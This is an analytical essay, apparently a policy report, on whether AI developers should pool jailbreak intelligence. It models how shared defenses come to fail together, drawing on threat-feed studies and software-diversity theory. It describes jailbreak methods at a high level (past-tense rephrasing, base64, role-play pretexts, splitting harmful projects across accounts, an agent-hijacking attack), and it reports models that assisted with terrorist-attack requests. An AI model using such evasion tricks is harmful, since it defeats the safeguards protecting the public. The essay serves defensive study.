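Defenders subscribe to threat feeds, which are lists of indicators that security companies and volunteer groups publish and regularly update. If feeds on the same subject were nearly complete, they would contain nearly the same entries. Li, Dunn and colleagues tested for this overlap in *Reading the Tea Leaves*, using 47 feeds of IP addresses (the numbers that identify machines on the internet) and eight feeds of file hashes (short fingerprints that identify files). They collected the feeds hourly from December 2017 to July 2018. The sources included public blocklists, commercial services and Facebook's ThreatExchange, where hundreds of organizations shared data.

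Li and colleagues sorted the IP feeds into six categories by what the listed machines had done, and compared only feeds within a category. Among machines that had scanned the internet for weaknesses, 73% appeared in just one feed. Among those that had tried to guess passwords by brute force, 88% did. In the other four categories, which covered malware, botnets, remote exploits and spam, the figure was over 97%. The pattern was much the same in data from 2016.

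Some of those unique entries must be mistakes, since the same mistake will seldom appear in two feeds. Attackers also change addresses often, so two feeds may list the same attacker under different addresses. Even so, the figures are so high that a defender with one feed was almost certainly missing most of what the others had found.

Li and colleagues also checked the scan feeds against a network telescope run by the University of California, San Diego. The telescope is a block of over 16 million internet addresses that almost nobody uses, so a machine that contacts many of them is probably scanning at random. In the first three months of 2018, the telescope recorded 20.7 million scanning addresses. The nine scan feeds together listed fewer than 2% of them. They listed about 10% of the machines that had scanned more than 10,000 of the telescope's addresses in a day.

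Pooling nine lists still left almost everything out. The larger scanners were the most likely to be listed, a pattern that makes capture-recapture estimates too low.

Two of the brute-force feeds show how large the error can be. Dangerrulez Brute had 10,142 addresses, and 93% of them were also among the 542,167 in Badips SSH. Capture-recapture on these two lists gives a total of about 583,000 addresses. But the nine brute-force feeds together had 760,263, so the true number must have been at least that high, apart from any false entries. Either the two feeds drew on much the same attackers or one had copied from the other.

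Expensive feeds do not overlap much more than free ones. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen et al., 2020) compared data from two leading commercial vendors, which one of the researchers could access as an intern at a company that subscribed to both. Vendors at that end of the market charge roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. Both vendors claimed to track the same 22 groups of attackers, but what they listed for each group from 2013 to 2018 overlapped by an average of only 2.5% for file hashes, 2.8% for IP addresses and 4.0% for web domains. The highest overlap for any group was 21%.

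They also compared five months of the vendors' indicators without sorting them by attacker. The second vendor had 13% of the first vendor's indicators, while the first had only 1.3% of the second's. By the capture-recapture reasoning, those percentages are estimates of the two vendors' coverage. The real figures could be higher if the vendors' customers attract different attackers, but neither vendor can have seen close to everything.

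When both vendors did list the same indicator, the slower one listed it more than a month later on average. That average comes from only 44 indicators, but it suggests that sharing can also give defenders earlier warning of attacks they would eventually have found anyway. A manager at an oil and gas company told Bouwman and colleagues that the network it shared with other companies in its sector quite often had information before its paid providers did.

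*Helping hands*, a later study by Bouwman and Le Pochat, measured what a large community that shared threat data during the COVID-19 pandemic added to existing defenses. Existing abuse-detection systems had already flagged 58.4% of the domains on the community's blocklist when the community added them, but only 25.1% of those related to COVID-19. Sharing therefore added most where the attacks were of a new kind, which is encouraging for AI developers because new kinds of jailbreak keep appearing.

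Nobody has published a comparable study of jailbreaks, and it would be harder to do. IP addresses can be matched exactly, but two jailbreaks may use the same trick in different words, so whoever compares the lists has to decide whether to count them as one. If every rewording counts as a new jailbreak, the lists will hardly overlap and the estimated total will be enormous, whereas the overlap may be large if only the underlying trick counts.

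### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

The best public evidence on how AI developers' knowledge differs comes from the summer of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's released models. They published the results on the same day in August. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside their models to allow the tests, so the results reflect what the models had learned in training, not all the safeguards a user would encounter.

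In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) report Anthropic's side of the exercise. They had a version of Claude play users in well over a thousand long conversations with each model, and had Claude score the results. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than the researchers had expected to help with clearly harmful requests, including for advice on terrorist attacks, if the operator's instructions encouraged it. A direct request was usually enough. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason before answering, was much more resistant.

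It is less clear that OpenAI had missed this. OpenAI (2025) wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched its own research priorities. OpenAI also credited Anthropic with testing for behaviors that OpenAI's own tests did not emphasize, such as reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without permission. OpenAI seems to have gained mainly new test scenarios, rather than learning of weaknesses it had missed.

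OpenAI tested resistance to jailbreaks with 60 forbidden questions, each disguised in about 20 ways, such as by translating it into another language or adding distracting instructions. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were most vulnerable to questions rewritten in the past tense. They sometimes answered when asked how people used to do something harmful instead of how to do it. OpenAI's o3 mostly resisted past-tense questions but sometimes complied with requests written in base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits.

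The gaps therefore differed to some degree, which makes pooling worthwhile, but they also overlapped. Past-tense phrasing also worked, and more consistently, on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Anthropic ran a further test in which another Claude agent looked for misbehavior without a script. On all six models from both companies, it mainly found prompts that led to misuse. Most of these used educational, role-playing or fictional pretexts, which neither company would have needed to learn about from the other.

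Some of the differences were also smaller than they looked. Claude scored slightly worse than o3 and o4-mini on the 60 questions, but OpenAI's staff read through the errors and concluded that most of the gap came from the AI grader, which had trouble recognizing refusals that also offered a harmless alternative. A developer that received only the scores would have been misled about its model.

In a separate set of tests, OpenAI replayed conversations that its human testers had designed to make OpenAI's own models break their operators' instructions. Claude did well, even better than o3, which OpenAI had expected because its testers had tailored the attacks to its own models. A company that receives such a collection may find that many of the attacks don't work on its model. That is useful to know, but a competitor's long list can add less coverage than its length suggests.

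Anthropic said OpenAI's results had helped it learn about limitations in its own models, the clearest statement from either company that the other had found something useful. Neither company measured how many of the weaknesses were new to it, so the exercise supports pooling but does not quantify the gain.

Such tests also take a lot of work. Anthropic had built its testing software for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors using the software's tools in about 6% of conversations. Bowman and colleagues expect closely coordinated tests to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety work. They think publishing test materials could reach more developers with less effort.

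### Alerts that cost more time than they save

Every shared report takes someone's time, even if it turns out to be useless. Li and colleagues found addresses belonging to GitHub and Dropbox on feeds that list machines involved in malware. A company that automatically blocked everything on those feeds would have cut its staff off from services they needed. Of the 47 feeds, 33 contained at least one address that could not receive traffic when the feed added it, though some feeds may have listed such addresses on purpose.

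Customers who pay for threat-intelligence feeds seem to care more about saving their analysts' time than about coverage. Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 security professionals, who preferred small, carefully selected feeds for this reason and hardly worried about attacks that such feeds might leave out. One manager described phoning clients at two in the morning about critical alerts that very often proved false.

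Government alerts have had similar trouble. The US government runs a free service, Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), that lets agencies and companies exchange threat indicators automatically. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the service added participants in 2019 and 2020 but made limited progress on the quality of the information (DHS OIG, 2022).

AI developers would need more time to handle each report than banks do. A bank can add a web address to a blocklist in seconds, but a developer that hears of a jailbreak has to try it on its own model, in several wordings, and then judge whether the answers would help an attacker. Fifty reports of jailbreaks that unlock nothing dangerous could keep a small team busy for weeks.

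### Free-riding and falling participation

Even a useful exchange can fail if members would rather receive reports than send them. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn analyzed this problem in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003), written when the government was promoting ISACs. In their model, each firm chooses how much to spend on security, and some of what it learns from that spending also protects the firms it shares with.

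A firm that shares with nobody spends until another dollar on security would save only a dollar in losses. Once firms share, each gets some protection from the others' spending and so cuts its own. That need not be bad, because a firm can now reach its old level of security for less money. Firms end up more secure if the information they receive more than makes up for the spending they cut, and less secure if it falls short. Lower spending also means less searching, which may leave more attacks undiscovered.

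The more serious problem is that each firm does best if the others keep sending reports and it sends none. If they all reason this way, they stop sharing and spend too little on security, so Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn concluded that firms need some incentive to share.

The two developers with 60 and 50 attacks are in this position. B hands over 30 attacks that A did not know and receives 40. If B stops reporting, it still has those 40 and no longer helps a competitor. A then gets nothing and soon has a reason to stop as well. The Forum's agreement is voluntary, so nothing in it prevents this. The Forum's small size probably helps, because in a group of six it is fairly obvious who never sends anything. Anonymous reports would make that harder to see.

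AIS shows how a sharing program can shrink when membership is optional. The following figures come from DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025).

| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
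| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Two contributors account for most of the swings in the last column. The collapse in 2022 came when a federal participant that had shared about nine million items stopped sharing. The recovery in 2024 came mainly from a single company that joined in March of that year and supplied 89% of the items in the collection open to all participants. That company runs a security platform and passes on data pooled from its own customers, but the program will fall back to its 2023 level if the company leaves.

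Free-riding fits these figures, since most participants evidently contributed little. It does not explain why so many left, because free-riders benefit from staying and receiving what others share. The Record reported in 2024 that the inspector general attributed part of the decline to the lack of a strategy for recruiting and keeping participants who would supply data. Poor alerts may have driven others away. The inspector general asked 135 participants for their views on the program, but only ten replied. All ten were private organizations, and they found it useful.

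The program costs about $1 million a month, and in 2025 the agency in charge had not decided whether to continue it if the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act expired. The defense bill that the House passed in 2026 would require the government to keep some way to share indicators in real time, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

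An AI exchange would be even more exposed to the loss of one contributor. If it had six members and the company with the best red team left, the others could lose a large part of what they learn from the exchange. The number of members that had recently told the others something new would be a better measure of the exchange's health than the total number of reports.

### A jailbreak has no patch

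The comparison with cybersecurity is weakest once a warning has arrived. In cybersecurity, someone who knows about a problem can usually do something definite about it. A software flaw is a mistake in a particular piece of code, so the vendor corrects the code and customers remove the flaw by installing the new version. Many indicators are even easier to act on. For example, blocking a web address stops all traffic to it.

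A jailbreak usually has no single fix. A filter can't catch the past-tense trick by looking for particular words, since any harmful question can be put in the past tense. A developer also can't just have its model refuse questions about the past. In one case that OpenAI counted as a failure, Claude described how people promoted racism in earlier times, including segregation laws and propaganda, and much of that answer could have come from a school history book. The developer has to train the model to distinguish historians from attackers, and stricter training will turn away more historians, much as Anthropic's new classifier for Claude Fable 5 turned away more innocent programmers.

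To cover a jailbreak, a developer needs a defense that works as well as knowledge of the attack. OpenAI had the past-tense trick in its collection of test attacks, but the trick still worked on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Older tricks, such as telling the model to play a character with no rules, had largely stopped working on Claude by 2025, so developers do eventually close these gaps.

A and B each reach 60% coverage only if they can defend against every attack they hear about. If each can build a working defense against just half of the attacks that are new to it, A can defend against 75 of the 150 attacks and B against 70. A's coverage then rises from 40% to 50%, and B's from 33% to 47%. That is still a large gain, but it depends as much on what each developer does with the other's reports as on how many it receives.

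## How shared information makes defenses alike

The more a company relies on others' work to build a defense, the more that defense will resemble other companies' defenses, and the more likely it is to miss the same new attacks.

Few people have raised this worry about AI safeguards. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues come closest in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026). They warn that AI models are becoming a monoculture, a population of systems so alike that most share the same weakness. But they blame the way companies train models and don't discuss threat-intelligence sharing. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which takes an insurer's perspective, lists universal jailbreaks among the events that could cause losses at many independent businesses at once. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to exchange jailbreak data and mitigations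 routinely, but don't consider whether the developers' defenses would converge.

Nobody appears to have measured how sharing affects the similarity of AI safeguards. The claim that it makes them more alike is an inference from what developers share and how they build defenses. The table ranks five things developers can share or pool by how much of a defense's design each one transmits, from most to least.

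| What developers share | What becomes common | What each developer still designs |
|---|---|---|
| Finished fixes | The defense itself, including its mistakes | Little beyond the settings |
| Training examples | Part of what the defense learns from | The classifier or model, and the rest of its training data |
| Guidance on what to block | The line between allowed and refused requests | The means of enforcing that line |
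| Tests and severity ratings | Which weaknesses get attention first | The fixes for them |
| The search for attacks | Which attacks nobody has looked for | The whole defense |

### Finished fixes and open safety classifiers

Anyone can download several ready-made safety classifiers for free. *OneShield* (2025), a paper on guardrails for language models, describes Meta's Llama Guard, which looks for unsafe prompts in conversations with AI, and Google's ShieldGemma, which looks for harassment, hate speech and violence. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025.

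Most classifiers learn from thousands of labeled examples without access to the policy behind the labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a model that takes a written policy and the text to check, reasons about how the policy applies, and gives a verdict. A company can change what it blocks by rewriting the policy, without retraining the model.

Two companies that run gpt-oss-safeguard with different policies will block different content. But if an attacker finds a wording that the model misclassifies, that wording may well work against both. The attacker can also download the model and test wordings on it without any company monitoring the attempts.

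In March 2026 OpenAI published ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, written as prompts for this model (*Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*). Companies that use both the model and the policies all have the same defense.

Those companies would also share the model's many errors. In one of OpenAI's tests, a model had to judge each text under several policies at once, and an answer counted only if every judgment was right. The larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard scored 46.3% and GPT-5 scored 43.2%, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. The test is strict, so gpt-oss-safeguard does much better on a single policy.

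The known early users are mostly online platforms and safety firms. OpenAI tested the model with Discord, SafetyKit, Tomoro and ROOST, a non-profit that OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox set up to build shared safety tools. ROOST also plans to offer policy templates and evaluation datasets so that smaller platforms don't have to make their own.

A free component can spread widely. ROOST's *Open collaboration in action inside the open safeguard hackathon* reports that one classifier for detecting sexual images is downloaded 90.5 million times a month from Hugging Face, a site where people publish AI models. The number of users is much smaller, since one automated system may download the same file many times, but a flaw in the classifier would still appear in many places.

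The largest AI developers have less reason to depend on an open classifier. OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and large developers have the traffic and staff to produce such examples. Shared classifiers therefore probably make defenses more alike mainly among smaller companies. But OpenAI runs an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, that works the same way as the open model. An attacker might practice on the open model before attacking Safety Reasoner, though it is unclear how well the attacks would transfer.

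### Training examples

In *Rapid Response* (2024), researchers generated many variations of a few known jailbreaks and fine-tuned a guard model, a classifier that screens conversations, on the results. The guard model then stopped far more attacks, including some kinds that were not in its training data, and refused only modestly more innocent requests. Generating the variations was important for stopping new kinds of attack.

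Two developers who work from the same reports may still make different mistakes, because each produces its own variations. If one produces them in twelve languages and the other only in English, their classifiers will probably differ on an attack in Turkish.

That difference disappears if someone produces the variations once for everybody. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would, among other things, host shared datasets for training classifiers. Shared datasets would save each company much work, and a small company might get a far better classifier than it could train alone. But the classifiers would all learn from the same data, and an attack unlike anything in that data might get past all of them.

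The file's labels matter as well, because whoever labels a past-tense question about racism as an attack or as history decides for every recipient.

The effect of a shared file depends on what else a developer trains on. If a developer adds 3,000 shared examples to 200,000 of its own, they will change how its classifier handles one kind of attack and not much else. Newcomers that train only on the 3,000 would end up with very similar classifiers. Refusal training probably leaves more room for difference, because each company applies the examples to a different underlying model.

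### Guidance on what to block

Some guidance concerns when a company should add safeguards. Every member of the Frontier Model Forum has published a safety framework, a plan that sets capability thresholds and the steps the company will take when a model reaches them. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) gives members common guidance on cyberattack risks, because thresholds and mitigations for them are hard to work out. If members adopt the same threshold and it is too high, they will all add safeguards too late.

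Guidance on individual requests affects the safeguards more directly. Staff turn it into instructions for the people who label training data, examples of proper refusals, and policies for reviewers. Each company still builds its own classifier, but all the classifiers are meant to draw the same line between acceptable and unacceptable requests. A company can also copy a line that a competitor has published, without any agreement between them. For example, when Anthropic brought back Claude Fable 5, it published a detailed list of the harms that the model's cybersecurity classifiers are and are not designed to prevent.

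When companies use the same rules for what to refuse, they help an attacker whose requests never break those rules. Suppose a harmful project takes eight steps, and company A allows each of them because it looks innocent alone. If company B has its own rules, it might refuse the fifth step, and someone there might then look into the refusal, notice the project and warn A. If B follows the same guidance as A, the project goes through at both companies. No classifier has made a mistake, so neither company has a failure to investigate.

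### Tests and severity ratings

A shared test affects which weaknesses developers work on, even though they can still build whatever defense they like. MLCommons, an industry group that produces benchmarks, tests how far a model's safety score falls when harmful requests are disguised using jailbreaks. All 39 models it tested scored lower under attack than in normal use. The group hopes developers will use the measure to improve their systems, and it plans to write the attacks as code so that anyone can reproduce them (MLCommons, 2026).

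FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) goes a step further by setting a minimum standard. To meet it, a model has to withstand attacks built from publicly documented techniques that other leading developers already defend against. FAR.AI also recommends particular defenses:

- monitoring the model's reasoning
- monitoring its internal signals
- using independent filters for inputs and outputs
- strengthening the instruction hierarchy, which is the model's ranking of whose instructions win when they conflict

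The recommendations convey more about how to design defenses than the standard does, because developers who follow them will end up with the same kinds of layers. Each developer still has to build its own layers, so the layers needn't have the same gaps.

Suppose two models have the same 100 weaknesses and each developer has time to fix 30. If the developers choose at random, they will fix about nine of the same ones, and about 51 weaknesses will be fixed in at least one model. If both follow the same shared ranking, they will fix the same 30, and the other 70 will remain in both models.

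The list still helps each developer if it puts the most serious weaknesses first. The Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework could make defenses more alike, since Tom's Hardware reports that the Forum wants it to be a standard for teams developing patches at different companies. A developer can limit this effect by keeping some time for weaknesses that only its own testers consider important.

### One search instead of several

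Exchanging lists of attacks can make developers' defenses alike, even though the lists contain no defensive designs. This happens if developers respond by searching less for new attacks themselves, just as firms in Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn's model spend less on security when they share information. If the developers still searching miss an attack, it will then be new to everyone.

Suppose three companies' models have the same flaw, and each company's red team has a 30% chance of finding it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one team finds it is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, and if the companies share their results, all three learn of it. If they replace their teams with a better joint team that has a 50% chance of finding the flaw, they are more likely to miss it, so the harm in this example comes from merging the teams rather than sharing the results.

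Some teams already test many companies' models. Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute reported in *State of Jailbreaks* in December 2025 that every frontier model could still be jailbroken, although the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. A team like that can try at one company what worked at another, but it also brings the same habits and assumptions to each company.

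OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the institute's American counterpart, found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on the user's behalf. At first, the testers thought attackers couldn't exploit them. After further analysis, they combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the resulting attack succeeded about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

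If the testers had kept to their first conclusion, someone else would have had to find the attack. That is a reason for companies to keep their own red teams even when government testers are good.

### Likeness that sharing did not cause

AI models had a lot in common before their developers agreed to share anything. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) gives three reasons. Most models use the same basic neural network design, the transformer. Their training data overlaps because many developers use Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Developers also commonly use human ratings of a model's answers to train it.

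Distillation adds to the similarity because a student model learns from its teacher's answers. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues note that DeepSeek used its R1 model to train versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. People outside the companies have also trained open models from five developers on text said to come from Claude Opus 4.5. DeepSeek's own models may be students too. Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of continuing to extract results from American models to develop a new chatbot. Student models can pick up traits that are not visible in the text they learn from, and Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that they can also pick up shared weaknesses.

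The safeguards are also similar in design, with the same mix of classifiers and in-house red-teaming that CNAS (2026) describes in a short history of jailbreaks. People who change jobs within the industry also bring what they know with them. Several of Anthropic's founders, for instance, came from OpenAI. Nobody seems to have studied how much such moves affect safeguards.

Similar methods may well fail under similar conditions. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) considered seven conditions that might defeat seven techniques for keeping AI systems from causing harm. Three of the techniques, including training on ratings from people and training on ratings from other AI systems, fit easily into the way companies train models now, and those three shared almost all their weak points. The comparison rests on judgment, not experiments, and mostly concerns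 systems that develop dangerous aims of their own. But the reasoning also applies to safeguards against misuse, because a flaw in a training process can weaken two defenses that both depend on it.

Different AI models can have the same blind spots even without sharing threat intelligence. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), researchers had groups of AI agents write and review code over several rounds. Different models kept introducing the same security flaws, such as one that lets an attacker redirect a website's visitors to another address. After the reviewing agents had approved the code, they didn't notice when flaws came back.

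Some of the apparent similarity between defenses comes from the requests used to test them. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, put seven safeguards around a small open model and attacked each one separately, using 100 harmful requests. The safeguards tended to fail on the same requests, but two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model agreed about as closely, and no pair of safeguards was measurably more alike than those two runs. For pairs that didn't include the guard classifier, controlling for how easily each request succeeded against the unprotected model removed 71% of the association. If two companies both fail to stop a request, the reason may be that models in general rarely refuse it.

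Whatever leading models have in common, their safeguards were still far from equally good in July 2026. FAR.AI tested four of them under identical conditions and found 448 distinct universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, 2026).

It would be hard to tell how much sharing adds to the similarity between defenses. If the same new attack defeats two models, the reason could be a shared dataset, a common teacher model or training on the same web pages. The Forum's members could learn more by testing their models against the same unfamiliar attacks before and after an exchange and checking whether their failures overlap more afterward.

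### When a report leads away from the usual design

An attack report can also make defenses less alike. Developers have standard responses to familiar jailbreaks, such as more training or another classifier. An unfamiliar attack may have no standard response, so each company has to devise its own. If a report describes attackers who spread a project over hundreds of accounts, with nothing suspicious in any single conversation, one company might start comparing accounts, while another might limit what new accounts can do.

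Learning of a new attack can also change which defense a developer thinks is best. In the first attack that Alotaibi and Ahmed tried, a search program assembled prompts from a stock of ready-made sentences. A guard classifier cut the attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, while the other six safeguards did little or nothing. Every company that knew only this result would have good reason to install the guard classifier and skip the other six. Alotaibi and Ahmed then tried an AI model that kept rewriting its own prompts. It got past the guard classifier 19% of the time, with a thirtieth of the search effort.

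No developer is publicly known to have chosen an unusual defense because of another company's report. Anthropic, for instance, responded to Amazon's report on Claude Fable 5 with another classifier. A busy team will often choose the kind of defense it already knows how to build, and if the report includes a tested fix, the team has even less reason to look for something different.

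## A probability model of the trade-off

Aircraft makers faced a similar choice between separation and sharing. Airbus used several differently written versions of the flight-control software in its A320, so that one programming mistake would be less likely to disable them all. Boeing decided against this for the 777 because keeping the versions different would have limited what software engineers could discuss with system engineers, and Boeing relied on those discussions to catch mistakes in the requirements. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes both decisions and reviews the probability theory that applies to them.

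In that theory, a version is one of several programs that different teams write to do the same job. A demand is an occasion when the job has to be done, such as when a reactor overheats and must be shut down. For AI developers, a version can stand for one company's whole defense and a demand for an attack. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, made much the same substitution for intrusion detectors, programs that look for signs of hackers in a network. Although attackers act on purpose, a defender doesn't know which attack will come next and so has to reason in probabilities.

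Most of the results concern joint failure, the case in which an attack gets past both developers.

### Why separate teams fail on the same attacks

Two teams that never talk may still struggle with the same attacks. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) analyzes the consequences using a difficulty function θ(x), the probability that a defense built by a given process fails against attack x. The process includes the methods, staff, budget and anything else that shapes the defense. If 100 developers each built a defense by the same process and 30 failed against x, θ(x) would be about 0.3.

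Suppose two developers follow the same process without any contact. Against one particular attack their failures are independent, so both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x). To get the joint failure rate for the next, unknown attack, average θ(x)² over all attacks, counting each as often as it occurs. The average of a square always equals the square of the average plus the variance, so:

joint failure = (mean difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

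The first term is the probability that the developers would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance is positive unless every attack is equally hard to stop, so developers who use the same process will fail together more often than that, even if they share nothing.

For example, suppose half of all attacks succeed with probability 0.1 and the other half with probability 0.5. The mean probability is 0.3, so the joint failure rate would be 0.09 if failures were independent. The true rate is the average of 0.1² and 0.5², which is 0.13. The extra 0.04 is the variance in success probability across attacks.

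When an attack gets past one developer, that is evidence that the attack is a hard one. The chance that it comes from the harder half rises from 1/2 to 5/6, so the chance that it also gets past the other developer rises from 30% to 43%.

The gap can be much wider when failures are rare. In an invented example from Littlewood and colleagues, 99% of demands never cause trouble, and on each of the remaining 1%, between 10% and 70% of the programs that a team might write would fail. On average, a program fails on 0.58% of demands. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.0034% of demands, but in the example they both fail on 0.37%, about 110 times as many. The same may be true of a leading AI model's safeguards if they stop almost all attacks and fail on a few that are hard for every developer to stop.

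Experiments support the basic result. Most recently, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) tested 48 versions of one program that AI agents wrote. The result also fits Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, in which safeguards tended to fail on the same requests. The right baseline for judging the effect of sharing is therefore isolation, in which developers' failures are already correlated.

### Different methods, different weak points

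A project manager who wants versions to fail on different demands can require the teams to use different programming languages, tools or testing methods. This is called forced diversity. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to cover it by giving each method its own difficulty function. For developers A and B:

joint failure = A's mean difficulty × B's mean difficulty + covariance of the two difficulties

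The covariance is positive if the attacks that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. If A and B use the same method, it equals the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula. But a covariance can be negative, so two developers with different methods can fail on the same attack less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose half of all attacks disguise a harmful request, and the other half split a harmful project into steps that look innocent. Method A examines each conversation closely, so it fails against 10% of disguised requests and 50% of split projects. Method B compares activity across accounts and over time, so it fails against 50% of disguised requests and 10% of split projects. Method C works like B but much worse, failing against 80% of disguised requests and 40% of split projects.

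| Methods the two developers use | Both fail on a disguised request | Both fail on a split project | Joint failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| A and B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| A and C | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

The covariance is −0.04 for both mixed pairs, so pairing A with C gains as much from the difference in methods as pairing A with B. But a different method helps only if it is also reasonably good, and C is so much weaker than A that the pair with C does slightly worse than two developers using A.

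Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project, since some problems are hard whatever the method. A group of developers still does well to spread its teams across the available methods. Littlewood and Miller proved that, other things being equal, five teams with three methods should split two, two and one rather than three, one and one when the system needs only one working version. When the system relies on a majority vote among versions, mixing methods can make it less reliable.

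### Testing against the same attacks

Those results describe finished defenses, but developers keep testing and repairing theirs. Popov and Littlewood added testing to the theory in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (2004). Testing makes each version more reliable, but may also make the versions more alike if they all undergo the same tests.

For an AI developer, a test suite would be a set of attacks to try on its own model. Popov and Littlewood treat each suite as a random draw from all the suites that the same method of writing tests could produce. They assume that developers notice every failure and that every repair works. One repair may stop many attacks outside the suite, because a single weakness often allows several attacks.

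Let r(x, t) be the probability that a defense still fails against attack x after its developer has tested it with suite t and made repairs. Let m(x) be the average of r(x, t) over all possible suites. If each developer draws its own suite, their failures against x remain independent, so both fail with probability m(x)². If they use the same suite t, both fail with probability r(x, t)². Nobody knows in advance which suite that will be, so r(x, t)² has to be averaged over the suites too, and the average of a square again brings in a variance:

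joint failure on attack x, separate suites = m(x)²

joint failure on attack x, same suite = m(x)² + variance of r(x, t) across suites

Averaging these over all attacks gives the full result for two developers with the same process and the same suite:

joint failure = (mean difficulty after testing)² + variance of difficulty across attacks + average variance across suites

Only the last term comes from using the same tests. It is large when luck determines whether a given suite exposes a weakness or misses it completely.

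Suppose an attack gets past half of all untested defenses, and any test suite has an even chance of exposing the weakness behind it. After testing, each defense fails with probability 0.25, whether or not the two developers used the same suite. With separate suites, both defenses fail with probability 0.25 × 0.25, or 0.0625. With the same suite, there is an even chance that it misses the weakness, and then both fail with probability 0.5 × 0.5, so the overall probability that both fail is 0.125, twice as high as with separate suites. Neither developer could detect the difference from its own results, which are equally good in both cases.

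If the developers use different methods, the last term becomes a covariance. It could in principle be negative, in which case the same suite would give a better pair than separate suites. Popov and Littlewood did not know what conditions would cause this and found it hard to imagine in practice.

The same mathematics may apply to other things that teams share. For example, a manager might answer one team's question about an ambiguous requirement and send the answer to every team. Popov and Littlewood suggest treating that answer as a small test suite for all the versions. A wrong answer would make every version fail on the cases it covers. The Frontier Model Forum's guidance on dual-use prompts could similarly correct or introduce the same errors in every developer's defenses.

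In *Modeling the Impact of Testing on Diverse Programs*, Bishop (2015) counted faults instead of failures. Suppose two defenses have 100 weaknesses each, including 20 in common, and each developer removes half of its own. If both developers remove weaknesses in the same order, about 10 of the remaining 50 will be common, which is still 20%. If each removes a random half, only about 5 will be common, or 10%.

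Bishop's result for a common order assumes that the order is unrelated to how widespread each weakness is. Starting a shared list with the weaknesses that most developers have will make their remaining weaknesses less alike, while starting with rare ones will make them more alike. A jailbreak exchange that first addresses attacks that work on everyone's models should therefore preserve fewer common gaps.

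### Adding tests instead of replacing them

The doubling in the single-attack example came from using one test suite instead of two. Two developers who exchange attack reports can each keep their own tests and add the other's.

If every repair works without breaking anything else, and both developers keep searching as hard as before, adding the other developer's tests can shorten but not lengthen the list of attacks that defeat A and the list of those that defeat B. Joint failures are the attacks on both lists, so the added tests can't increase them.

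Pooling does raise the correlation, as it did in the earlier example of a hundred attacks. In the single-attack example, suppose both developers run both suites. Each now fails only if it had the weakness and both suites missed it, which has probability 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. The probability that both fail is still 0.0625, the same as with separate suites. An attack that gets past A therefore has a 50% chance of getting past B, up from 25% before pooling.

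Joint failure stayed the same because B had already dealt with everything it reported to A. It falls only if a report helps the recipient close a gap that the sender still has. For example, B might report a jailbreak that uses the past tense, and A's training against it might also stop questions about an imaginary future, which still work on B's model. Popov and Littlewood wrote that pooling suites must make the pair more reliable unless the second suite finds no faults. That is too strong, because the second suite did find faults in the case where joint failure stayed the same.

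They also considered how much work the tests take. If tests are hard to write but easy to run, each developer should run both suites. If running them takes most of the work, each developer can run only one suite, and two different suites are better than one suite used twice. Jailbreaks are probably closer to the first case, because finding a new one should usually take longer than trying it on another model.

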